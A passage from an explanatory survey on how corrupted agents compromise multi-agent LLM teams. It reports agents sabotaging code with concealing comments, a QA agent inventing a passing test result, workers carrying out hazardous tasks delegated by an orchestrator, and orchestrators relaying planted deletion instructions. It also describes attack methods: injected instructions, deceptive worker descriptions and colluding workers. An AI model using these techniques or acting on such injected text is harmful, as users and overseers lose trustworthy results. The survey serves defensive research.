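When other evidence contradicted the risky worker, the orchestrator still relied on it in an average of 72.0% of runs across the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. The $r$ in the steps above was therefore only about 0.28 on average, far too low for a detection rate of 0.74.

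The 72.0% rate covers only runs in which a contradiction arose, and it includes runs in which the risky worker merely kept permission to carry out the work. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the worker's authority outlasted a contradiction, less than 3% of the total. This may be why the rate is a poor guide to final harm. Under the OpenCode harness, for example, Kimi-K2.6 relied on the risky worker in 100% of runs with a contradiction but had the second-lowest harm score. Another language model did the scoring, and its agreement with human experts was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is complete agreement).

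More often, the orchestrator had no contradiction to act on. When it could choose how many workers to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any worker's response. When it had to consult all four, the figure was still 48.8%. The orchestrator could see a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks under the OpenCode harness but only 20.0% under the OpenClaw harness, even when OpenClaw had launched every worker the orchestrator asked for.

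Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, consulting all four workers cut the share in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share in which the risk spread through the team fell by only about five points, from 28.6%. Consulting more workers produced more evidence against the risky response, up from 16.2% to 35.2%, but also more evidence supporting it, up from 39.0% to 64.5%.

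Even with all four answers, the orchestrator often chose badly. When one worker recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The model names shown beside the workers affected the choice. After a contradiction, orchestrators adopted the risky answer in 58.0% of tasks when the names were accurate and in 69.9% when they had been switched. More capable workers can also make a manager easier to mislead, according to *The Capability Paradox* (2026), because they state their mistaken conclusions more confidently.

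The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a worker in the same model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. This gives developers some reason to get a second opinion from a different company's model.

Timing also made a large difference. When the orchestrator had consulted all four workers and a contradiction was on record, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if it changed course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. The experimenters did not control when corrections came, so some of this gap may exist because obvious dangers are easier to catch early. The evidence on repair is clearer, since the harm remained in 96.1% of cases once a worker had completed a dangerous action.

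Mao and colleagues tried two remedies for these failures, using MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the workers' identities improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses, but final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two. Under OpenCode, requiring a check before any change to the files roughly halved the score for missed risks, from 24.9 to 13.4, but final harm barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.3, and the average task took 341 seconds instead of 153. Under OpenClaw, where the orchestrator rarely saw a safer answer, the required check worsened six of the eight scores.

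### Orchestrated teams compared with the alternatives

An orchestrator that stops only some of a corrupted worker's bad output could still be better than no orchestrator. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of coordinating a team with one compromised agent, which gives false or nonsensical output or misuses its tools. Each team has four specialists in a field such as law, finance or healthcare.

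All three arrangements come from AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns each step. In round robin, the agents take turns in a fixed cycle, so this is not a one-way chain. In a swarm, all agents see the same messages and each one chooses who acts next. Kavathekar and colleagues ran 50 attack cases for each combination of model and arrangement. Averaging their results over the ten models gives these attack success rates:

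| Coordination | Mean | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (Magentic-One) | 43.6% | 20% | 60% |
| Fixed turns (round robin) | 47.4% | 26% | 66% |
| Agents choose who is next (swarm) | 47.4% | 28% | 70% |

The average attack success rate was only about four percentage points lower for orchestrated teams than for the swarm. Orchestrated teams had the lowest rate with five of the ten models and tied for lowest with a sixth, but they had the highest with both Gemini models. Most of the gap with the swarm comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate was 34% for the orchestrator and 70% for the swarm. Without that model, the averages are 44.7% and 44.9%. All ten models are now old, and the averages count the small ones as much as GPT-4o.

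The orchestrator's small lead may not come from filtering. Kavathekar and colleagues separate runs in which the team refused the harmful action from runs in which it tried and failed. In teams with an orchestrator and a compromised agent, nine of the ten models never refused, and the tenth, GPT-4o-mini, refused in 4% of cases. When an attack failed, it was nearly always because the team tried the harmful action and did not complete it. A more competent team with the same orchestrator might have completed more of these actions.

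## What happens when the orchestrator itself is corrupted?

An honest orchestrator can overrule a corrupted worker, but if the orchestrator is corrupted, the workers usually have no way to overrule it. In the account-balance team, the orchestrator could give the coder and the tester the same wrong specification, so that a faulty program would pass the tests even though the tester was honest. If the coder questioned the specification, the orchestrator could keep the question from the tester. It could also ignore both workers and deliver its own program.

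*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debating agents, gives a corrupted orchestrator similar powers. The orchestrator can change the debaters' tasks, form the final answer and use the tools that alter files. If the attacker wants a wrong answer, it ignores the debaters and returns one. Corrupted debaters find it harder to force a wrong answer, because an honest orchestrator still reads every response before deciding. When three of five debaters colluded on a false answer, enough to win any majority vote, the team got wrong only 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack.

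### Why workers go along

Developers often instruct workers to follow the orchestrator's plan. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests teams of one planner and one executor, and the executor's prompt requires it to carry out the planner's steps exactly in the order given.

Workers may also be less cautious about an orchestrator's request than about a user's. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 49 hazardous tasks in areas such as network attacks and data theft. GPT-5 carried out 11 of the tasks in full when it received them directly, but 30 when it worked under a more permissive orchestrator.

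Ying and colleagues attribute the rise to the worker's role, which they say makes the model more likely to comply. Another explanation is that the worker never saw the original task, so it may not have recognized the instruction's purpose. The count also includes any instruction the worker carried out in full, possibly including some that the orchestrator had already made harmless.

In a version of the test where workers had tools, by contrast, an orchestrator running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 delegated 33 of the 49 tasks after removing the harmful parts, and a worker running on the same model still refused 32 of those. Workers therefore don't always obey a corrupted orchestrator, though a worker that refuses this often may also reject legitimate requests.

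### How strongly a hub pulls on the others

A hub also has influence when it gives no orders and only takes part in a discussion. Abedini and colleagues describe this influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people's opinions change in groups. Agent $i$ updates its view in each round as follows:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

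- $b_i(t)$ is the agent's view after round $t$, expressed as a probability for each possible answer.
- $s_i$ is its view before the discussion.
- $\gamma_i$ is its innate stubbornness, the share of each new view that comes directly from $s_i$.
- $\alpha_i$ is its resistance to peers, the share of the remainder that comes from its own last view.
- $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$. An agent's weights add up to 1.

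Suppose first that nobody has any innate stubbornness, so every $\gamma_i$ is 0. In a star, a leaf gives all its peer weight to the hub, while the hub divides its own among the leaves. If all agents have the same $\alpha$ and the hub weighs the leaves equally, the team ends up agreeing on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, b_{\text{hub}}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{the mean of the leaves' first views}$$

With four leaves, the hub's first view counts for 50% of the group's final view and each leaf's for 12.5%. The hub has this advantage even if it is honest and as open to persuasion as the leaves.

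An attacker can do more by never changing its view ($\alpha = 1$). Suppose the honest agents keep 0.6 of their own view each round ($\alpha = 0.6$). Put the attacker's view at 1 and the honest agents' first views at 0. If the attacker is the hub, each leaf moves 40% of the remaining distance in every round, so after $t$ rounds it has covered

$$1 - 0.6^t$$

This is 40% after one round, 78% after three and 92% after five.

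If the attacker is one of the four leaves, it gets only a quarter of the hub's peer weight, so the hub moves $0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 10\%$ of the way towards the attacker's view in the first round. The other leaves don't move until the hub passes the influence on. In a complete graph of five agents, every honest agent is connected to the attacker and three honest peers, so it moves 10% of the remaining distance each round. The table shows how far the honest agents have moved towards the attacker's view.

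| Rounds | Attacker at hub: leaves | Complete graph: honest agents | Attacker on a leaf: hub | Attacker on a leaf: other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 27% | 21% | 9% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 46% | 38% |

All four columns eventually reach 100%. Abedini and colleagues show that a single completely stubborn agent, wherever it sits in the network, brings every agreeable agent connected to it, directly or through others, to its own view. The discussion can settle only when each agreeable agent's view equals the weighted average of its neighbours' views. For the agent furthest from the attacker's view, this means its neighbours must all be equally far from that view. The same must then hold for their neighbours, and so on until the chain reaches the attacker, whose distance is zero, so the furthest agent's distance must also be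 zero.

When no agent has innate stubbornness, topology therefore changes only how fast the attacker captures the team. Speed matters because most teams stop after a few rounds. In the example, an attacker at the hub moves the leaves 92% of the way in five rounds. An attacker in the complete graph needs 25 rounds to move the honest agents that far, and an attacker on a leaf needs 48 to move the other leaves that far.

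### When agents hold on to their first view

Innate stubbornness keeps the capture from being complete, because part of every new view comes from the agent's original one. If all honest agents have the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, a leaf under a stubborn hub settles at a mixture of its own first view and the hub's. The hub's share is

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, this is $0.32/0.52$, so the leaves stop 62% of the way to the hub's view however long the discussion lasts. Honest agents move 29% of the way to the attacker's view in the complete graph, and 15% on average when the attacker is on a leaf. Topology now changes the final result as well as the speed. Abedini and colleagues prove that the attacker has the most influence at the hub and the least on a leaf, provided that honest agents share the same $\psi$ and give the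 attacker the same weight in each topology. Their measured attack success rates follow the same order.

The hub's share doesn't depend on the number of agents or the weight that others give the attacker, because the hub is the only other agent a leaf hears. If honest agents weigh their peers equally, adding more honest agents weakens an attacker on a leaf or in a complete graph until it has almost no influence, but a corrupted hub keeps its full influence on every leaf. When Abedini and colleagues enlarged real teams from four agents to eight, the hub attacks weakened somewhat but kept most of their advantage.

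### Do language models behave like this?

The agents in these tests discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds without seeing the equation, and report a probability for each option after every round. Abedini and colleagues then fit $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $w$ to those probabilities. The fitted equation explained between 85% and 98% of their variance, depending on the language model and the set of questions. When they fitted it to only the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, it still explained 77% to 97%. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six models.

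This is a good fit for such a simple equation, but the experiment makes a good fit fairly likely. Views have often settled before the tenth round, which makes them easy to predict. The prompts also partly dictate how much beliefs change. For example, moderately agreeable agents are told to shift their belief by 30–40% if a peer exposes a real gap in their reasoning and by at most 5–10% if not. Agents without such prompts might follow a different pattern.

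Averaged over the six models, the hub attack misled honest agents in 80% of cases when their prompts made them highly agreeable and in 51% when they were moderately agreeable, as the equation predicts. GPT-5 mini showed the reverse pattern in complete graphs, where its highly agreeable agents gave in 2.5% of the time and its moderately agreeable ones 15.5%. The agreeable agents were probably following the honest majority, whereas in the equation, they move towards every peer in proportion to its weight.

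Real agents can also change their minds much faster than those in the worked example. In one discussion, Gemini 3 Flash agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five honest agents began with the obvious one. The attacker, on a leaf, insisted that a tool called "petFood" was the real messaging tool under an internal name. After one round, the hub gave petFood a probability of 80%. The other leaves followed the hub in the next round.

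### Corrupting the planner or the executor

The opinion model leaves out the orchestrator's power to assign work, but the *PEAR* experiments include it. The planner can inspect the environment but not change it. It sends a plan to the executor, which has tools for banking, Slack messages, travel booking or office work. The planner can revise the plan after reading the executor's report. The 84 ordinary tasks include paying a bill and booking a hotel. The attacker tries to make the team leak private information or take a harmful action, such as sending the attacker money.

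Dong and colleagues insert the attacker's request at five points. They add it to the planner's input, the planner's message to the executor, or the executor's reply, or they rewrite either agent's standing instructions. The GPT team uses GPT-5-mini as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor, while the Gemini team uses Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. These models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. The table gives the attack success rates for harmful actions.

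| Point of attack | GPT team | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Message to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's reply | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Planner's instructions | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Executor's instructions | 70.9% | 85.2% |

In the GPT team, attacking the planner worked better than attacking the executor, by 13.5 points when Dong and colleagues rewrote the agents' instructions. In the Gemini team, the difference disappeared for harmful actions but was again 13.5 points for leaks (76.8% against 63.2%). Dong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted planner distorts the whole plan, whereas a corrupted executor spoils only its own steps. In a small test, Huang and colleagues also found that corrupting the agent that gives the orders did slightly more harm.

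Dong and colleagues count corrupting the executor's reply as an attack on the executor, but the planner reads that reply, so the attack may succeed by misleading the planner. In the GPT team, both attacks on messages that the planner reads worked better than the attack on the message to the executor, but the Gemini team does not show this pattern. The wording of the attacks also differed between the two teams, so the columns are not a fair comparison of GPT with Gemini.

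The planner's lead is much smaller than the hub's in the opinion experiments, partly because the executor holds the tools and, if corrupted, can make a payment without persuading anyone. The attack success rates may also be close to a ceiling. When Dong and colleagues gave the harmful tasks to the teams directly as user requests, the GPT team completed 85.0% of them and the Gemini team 83.5%, about the same as when the attacks went through the planner.

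In runs without an attack, Dong and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks each team completed when one of its agents ran on a weaker model.

| Stronger and weaker model | Both weak | Only planner strong | Only executor strong | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% |
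| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

A stronger planner helped more than a stronger executor in the GPT and Gemini teams. In the GPT team, upgrading only the executor lowered the score. The Gemini team needed both upgrades to do well, and the DeepSeek models were too similar for the choice to matter much. The advantage of a strong planner may not extend to other kinds of work. In the web-search teams of Kim and colleagues, a strong orchestrator with weak workers did no better than a weak orchestrator with strong workers.

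A more capable planner also gave little protection. When GPT-5-nano was the executor, the team completed 82.5% of the harmful requests with GPT-5 as the planner and 85.0% with GPT-5-mini. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

### A hostile hub in a coordination game

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* compares a hostile hub with an honest one in a four-player game. In each round, every player broadcasts one word, then hunts either stag or hare. Hunting hare always earns 3 points, while hunting stag earns 10 if all four players do it and nothing otherwise. The hostile player always announces "stag" and then hunts hare. In the star, each leaf sees only the hub's word and knows that it cannot see the others. Each condition has 20 trials of five rounds, and the ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

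| Star | Rounds in which all four hunt stag | Honest players' choices that are stag | Honest players' points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile hub | 0% | 13% ± 3 | 2.6 ± 0.1 |
| Honest hub, hostile leaf | 0% | 28% ± 5 | 2.2 ± 0.2 |
| No hostile player | 0% | 24% ± 3 | 2.3 ± 0.1 |

With a hostile player, the first column is zero by the rules of the game, because that player never hunts stag. The second column shows how often honest players still try to cooperate. The third adds no new information, because nobody wins the 10 points in these stars and an honest player's average is therefore 3 times the share of rounds in which it hunts hare.

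With twenty trials, the intervals for cooperation run from 10% to 16% when the hub is hostile and from 23% to 33% when the hub is honest but another agent is hostile, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The study's explanation is that the leaves cannot check what a hostile hub tells them with any other agent.

A simpler explanation may be that the gap comes mostly from the hub's own choices, and that the leaves behave much the same under either hub. With a hostile hub, all three honest players are leaves, whereas with an honest hub, one of the three is the hub and sees every message. If the leaves cooperated 13% of the time in both cases, the honest hub would have to cooperate about 56% of the time to produce the whole gap. That is plausible, since honest players cooperated 50% of the time in the version where everyone saw every message.

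The hostile hub isn't clearly worse for the honest players either. They averaged 2.6 points under the hostile hub and 2.2 under the honest one. Cooperation cannot succeed once one player always hunts hare, so players who stop trying earn more. Players cooperated less under the hostile hub, but the game is a poor test of how much a corrupted orchestrator damages a team's work.

### Misleading an honest orchestrator

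An attacker can gain some of the orchestrator's power without replacing it, by using a compromised worker to influence it. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) assumes a design in which only the orchestrator knows the whole system, and so argues that a compromised worker has limited reach. However, a worker that can influence the orchestrator does not need that knowledge itself.

Orchestrators choose workers by reading their descriptions, some of which outside developers may have written. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a team of a planner and seven workers. They altered the description of one worker, which handled databases, without changing its software. The new description included text meant to steer the planner's other decisions, but it made no false claims about the worker's abilities.

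In the worst case, the planner almost stopped using the web-search worker, which took part in 3.8% of tasks, down from 60.4%. The team's success rate on research questions from GAIA fell from 84.3% to 37.3%, or from 43 to 19 of 51 tasks. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to be noise. Every worker carried out its assignment honestly, and the attack did not require the database worker to take part. The same attack lowered success from 68.6% to 46.0% in a second system, OWL, and all six language models that Yu, Ma and colleagues tried as planners underused the web worker in the same way.

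A malicious worker can also manipulate an honest orchestrator during the work. In *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), malicious workers try to make an honest supervisor send them tasks unrelated to their role. In one version, colluding workers refuse the supervisor's direct requests and accept them only through the main attacker. Without colluders, and with every agent running on the same model, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with GPT-5.6-Sol and 39% with Qwen3.8-Flash, the highest and lowest rates among five models. With four of the five, the team's success on its ordinary tasks fell by no more than 4 points, so an owner who monitored only task performance would probably miss the attack.

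Mao and colleagues describe a case in which the orchestrator itself passed on the attack. A user asked a team running on MiniMax-M2.5 to restore a memory file from a backup. The backup contained a planted instruction to delete another file. The first worker's report exposed the instruction, but the orchestrator still sent the backup's contents to a second worker, which saved the instruction in the team's memory and deleted the file. When the user returned with a new request, the orchestrator gave it to the second worker again.

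Yu, Ma and colleagues propose countering misleading descriptions with a filter that rewrites each worker's description before the planner sees it. The filter keeps only what the worker does, what input it needs, what output it returns and what limits apply to its use. In the case of the neglected web worker, the filter brought the success rate back to 84.3%. On teams with no altered description, it lowered the success rate by about 2 points. Because the filter relies on language models, an attacker who knows how it works could try to write a description that gets past it.

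## Is a chain fragile by nature, or for want of a final check?

In short programming exercises, a chain loses most of its fragility once an honest agent at the end can change the code. The main evidence is *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, a direct reply by McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) to Huang and colleagues' finding that chains are the weakest arrangement. With the largest Qwen model they tested, a sabotaged coder lowered the chain's score by 53.7 points without a correction stage and by 0.6 points with one. But the last agent was not attacked and could see the original task and all the earlier work, conditions that many chains do not meet.

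### The same chain with and without a fixer

McAllister and colleagues built a simplified MetaGPT. A product manager analyses the exercise, an architect designs the function, a project manager breaks the work into steps, an engineer writes the code and a quality assurance (QA) engineer reviews it. Each agent acts once, and all five run on the same model. In the basic version, the QA engineer only writes a report, so the team delivers the engineer's code unchanged.

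In the corrected version, the QA engineer has to declare whether it found a problem. If it did, a sixth agent, the fixer, reads the report and produces the final code. Otherwise, the engineer's code stands. Work never goes back to an earlier agent in either version.

The sabotaged engineer is told to write code that runs but contains subtle mistakes, with comments that hide them. McAllister and colleagues wrote a single set of instructions for all models because AutoTransform produced inconsistent ones, some of which models refused to follow. Their instructions present the sabotage as a test of the QA engineer, which may have made the models more willing to comply.

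The teams ran on ten open-weight models with 0.27 to 27 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). Each team attempted all 164 HumanEval exercises. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, which removes most of the randomness between runs. The table gives scores and drops, both in points, for teams given short role prompts.

| Model | Intact score without fixer | Drop without fixer | Drop with fixer |
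|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 61.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5 | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6 | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, 0.27B | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 36.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.8 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.1 | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1 | 23.8 | 2.4 |

MetaGPT's original, longer prompts gave similar results for the larger models. With the largest Qwen model, sabotage lowered the team's score by 39.0 points without the fixer, but with the fixer the sabotaged team scored 1.2 points higher than the intact one. With the largest Gemma model, the fixer cut the drop from 17.7 points to 1.8. The fixer also did little harm to intact teams, changing their scores by at most 1.2 points in either direction with models of 9 billion parameters or more.

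### How complete is the repair?

To test whether the drops could be due to chance, McAllister and colleagues compared results exercise by exercise. Let $b$ be the number of exercises that the team solves with an honest engineer but fails with a sabotaged one, and $c$ the number for which the reverse is true. If sabotage made no difference, each of these exercises would be equally likely to fall in either group. When $b$ is larger than $c$, the exact version of this test (McNemar's test) gives the probability of a split at least this uneven as

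$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For the largest Qwen model, $b$ was 88 and $c$ was 0 without the fixer, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With the fixer, $b$ was 1 and $c$ was 0. For the 12B Gemma model, adding the fixer reduced $b$ from 48 to 11 while $c$ stayed at 3, giving a $p$ of 0.057. None of the drops with a fixer was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

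McAllister and colleagues conclude that the fixer restores "statistical parity", but 164 exercises are too few to rule out a small loss. Across the three largest Gemma models with short prompts, sabotage still broke 23 results and improved only 5. If the results were independent, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. They are not quite independent, because all three models attempted the same exercises, but a small real loss seems likely. With the original prompts, sabotage broke 23 of the same models' results and improved 33, so the loss may depend on the prompt.

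McAllister and colleagues also examined the 19 cases with short prompts in which sabotage succeeded despite the fixer on a model of at least 9 billion parameters. In seven, the QA engineer approved bad code after reading it but not running it. In one case it invented a passing result for an input on which the program failed, and running that example would have exposed the bug.

In another 11 cases, the QA engineer reported a problem but the fixer's version still failed. In one of these, the QA engineer correctly explained that a program counted repeated prime factors only once, but the fixer added an unrelated shortcut and left the bug in place. In the last case, the largest Qwen model's only failure, the QA engineer found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase that the software used to recognize approved code, so the fixer never ran.

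### Why larger models are better at both jobs

A small model often writes faulty code anyway, so telling it to sabotage the code makes little difference. A larger model understands the exercise well enough to make a small change that matters, and the same understanding helps another copy of the model find that change. McAllister and colleagues call this a "compliance–correction symmetry".

The fixer's effect depends on two steps. If sabotage breaks $B$ exercises without correction, the QA engineer flags a share $q$ of them and the fixer repairs a share $f$ of those flagged, the number still broken is about

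$$B(1 - qf)$$

Greater capability raises all three quantities. In the basic chain, however, $f$ is zero because no agent acts on the QA report, so even a perfect reviewer would not reduce the number of broken exercises. With the fixer, broken exercises fell from 48 to 11 for the 12B Gemma model, which implies that $qf$ was about 77%. It was about 86% for the 27B Gemma model and 99% for the largest Qwen model.

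The saboteur's job is harder than the fixer's, though. The saboteur has to hide its mistake from agents who have the original exercise and three honest plans. HumanEval functions are short enough for a fixer to rewrite completely, so a model that solves 97.6% of the exercises needs little skill at repair once the QA engineer has sent it the code.

A reviewer that can block work may also be enough protection. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) tested this on HumanEval with an attacker that added a malicious function every time the coder wrote a program. With a tester but no reviewer, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Adding a reviewer that had to approve the program cut the success rate to 6.7% with GPT-4.1-mini, but only to about 95% with two models of 7 billion parameters. The reviewer could send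 work back to the coder, so this team was not a strict chain.

The MetaGPT chain that Huang and colleagues used had a reviewer that listed fixes, so McAllister and colleagues are not quite right to describe the chains in the original comparison as having no correction mechanism. But those fixes apparently had to go back through the corrupted engineer. The chains may have lacked an honest agent that could change the code, which the hierarchical systems had in their judge or critic.

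Some theoretical arguments assume that agents don't correct one another's mistakes. A proof in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that a chain fails whenever any of its agents errs. If later agents can repair mistakes, the same reasoning gives only an upper limit on the chain's failure rate.

### A fixed order with open information

A chain fixes the order in which agents act, but it need not restrict what they read. In the pipeline of McAllister and colleagues, every agent receives the original exercise and the outputs of all earlier agents. With the agents numbered from 1 to 6, the links are

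$$E = \{(i,j) : i < j\}$$

This graph has 15 links, while a chain in which each agent hears only its predecessor has five. The fixer can therefore get the exercise and the plans through paths that bypass the sabotaged engineer. The experiment shows that a linear order need not make a team fragile, but it does not test a chain with restricted information.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested a three-agent chain in which an attacker argued with a worker, which then reported its conclusion to a final agent. The questions were about facts in short invented stories. When the final agent saw only a fooled worker's report, it repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When it also received the original record, it made no errors in 780 cases, although the workers were still fooled at the same rate.

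The five final agents included GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, so weak models did not cause the failures. The stories were invented, so a final agent that had only a false report had nothing else to base its answer on, and nearly any model would have repeated the error.

Information can also disappear gradually. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a four-agent chain that analysed company accounts. Each agent saw only its predecessor's text. Without checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived. A check at the end lowered this to 58.4%, and checks at every handoff lowered it to 16.2%.

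Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than how it is done. But their check at the end of the chain could only flag a wrong figure, with no agent left to correct it, while their checks at handoffs passed corrections on. The comparison therefore varied both the timing of the check and whether errors could be corrected. In a related test, a checker with the true figures detected 91.9% of the errors after the first agent and still detected 67.1% after the last. A final agent able to correct errors against the company's accounts might have removed many of them, though fewer than the same agent placed early in the chain.

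Access to the evidence does not guarantee a correction either. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, later agents had the official evidence on political cases, but when they received a judgment that differed from the one they would have reached alone, they changed it only 42% of the time. These cases had no agreed right answer, so an agent could not test the inherited judgment as it could test a program.

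### Repairing a whole repository

HumanEval programs are a few lines long, but real software can fill thousands of files. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current coding agents repair larger pieces of work that another agent has wrongly submitted as finished. The new agent gets the original request and can edit all of the work, much like a fixer at the end of a chain. It gets no QA report and is not told that the first attempt failed.

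On one set of repository tasks, GPT-6-Sol succeeded 65.6% of the time from a clean start but only 33.5% of the time when it inherited the flawed work. The other four agents' success rates fell to between 13.0% and 30.6%. Across all five agents, the drop ranged from 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the typical inherited version already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

The agents usually looked at the inherited changes and accepted them. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. From a clean start, the agents passed most of those tests. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the tests supplied with the software and submitted the work without changing a file.

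The mistakes were unintentional, so the study does not show how a fixer would handle deliberate sabotage. A QA report might also help a great deal by telling the agent where to look. In the software tests by Wang and Mannby, a warning alone that the stored files might be unreliable cut errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. But locating a fault is not always enough. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol identified a defect in the inherited repository but did not complete the repair.

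### Corrupting a different role

McAllister and colleagues corrupted only the engineer. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moved the corruption between the design, coding and testing phases of three software teams, ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The attacker tried to hide a malicious function in the finished software. In ChatDev, corrupting only the design phase almost never worked, while corrupting only testing worked best. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, coding was the most dangerous phase to corrupt.

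ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer who can change the code, so its result fits the idea that the last agent who can edit matters most. This attacker needed specific code in the product, and designers do not write code, so the low risk from designers may not extend to other attacks, such as a subtly wrong specification.

Tests of corrupted planners give less reassuring results. In simulations by Bappy and colleagues, attacks on the planner succeeded 81% to 86% of the time, partly because the altered plans called fewer agents, leaving less opportunity for review. In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) paired a misled planner with a critic running on the same model. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the critic approved at least 95% of the plans, but with GPT-5 it flagged 68%. Wang counts a flagged plan as a successful attack and concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the same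 figures could mean that more capable critics notice more.

The final checker can also become the target. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita placed a security reviewer at the end of a team, and it stopped the basic attack completely. When the attacker added text to the code to mislead the reviewer, the attack succeeded 72% of the time. The saboteur in McAllister and colleagues' experiment also wrote misleading comments, but it never saw the QA report or adapted to it.

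A corrupted fixer would make the final edits, but only to programs that the QA engineer had flagged. An uncorrupted QA engineer would therefore limit the damage by approving good code. McAllister and colleagues did not test this case, and a chain whose fixer edits every program would lack that protection. For agents that take actions, *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) adds an authorization check with an independently derived policy, so an action needs more than a reviewing agent's approval.

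## When do links between peers protect a team, and when do they spread corruption?

The fixer at the end of a chain can undo sabotage partly because it has links to agents other than the saboteur. An extra link gives the receiver another source of true information, but it also lets a corrupted sender reach another agent. In the account-balance chain, for example, a link from the analyst to the tester would help expose a corrupted coder, but would also pass a corrupted analyst's mistakes to the tester. Links between peers help most when they bring information that has not passed through the corrupted agent. They do the most harm when honest agents cannot check a claim for themselves, or when a colleague's bad behavior appears to succeed and is easy to copy.

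### How many traitors a network can tolerate

Distributed computing, the study of machines that work together by exchanging messages, has had exact answers to a version of this question since the early 1980s. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the basic result in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), they retold it as a story about generals who must agree on whether to attack. Some generals are traitors, who can send any message they like, including different messages to different colleagues. The honest generals must all make the same choice, and if the commander is honest, they must follow the commander's order. With $f$ traitors and no way to sign messages, $n$ generals can be sure of succeeding only if

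$$n > 3f$$

Three generals therefore cannot be sure that the honest ones will act together if even one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Anna to attack, and Ben tells Anna that his own order was to retreat. Anna cannot tell whether Ben is lying or the commander gave conflicting orders. She has to attack, because the commander may be honest. But if the commander is the traitor, Ben really did receive an order to retreat, and by the same reasoning he has to obey it. Anna then attacks while Ben retreats, although both are honest. A fourth general would give them a majority to follow.

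In *The Byzantine Generals Strike Again* (1982), Dolev extended the result to networks in which some generals cannot reach each other directly. Every pair also needs at least $2f+1$ routes that share no generals except the two at the ends. The traitors can block or alter messages on at most $f$ of these routes, so at least $f+1$ true copies arrive and outnumber the false ones. With only $2f$ routes, the receiver might get equal numbers of true and false copies.

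Chains and stars have only one route between some pairs of agents, and a cycle has two. None of these layouts can guarantee agreement with even one traitor, however many agents they have. A complete graph can tolerate one traitor with four agents and two with seven.

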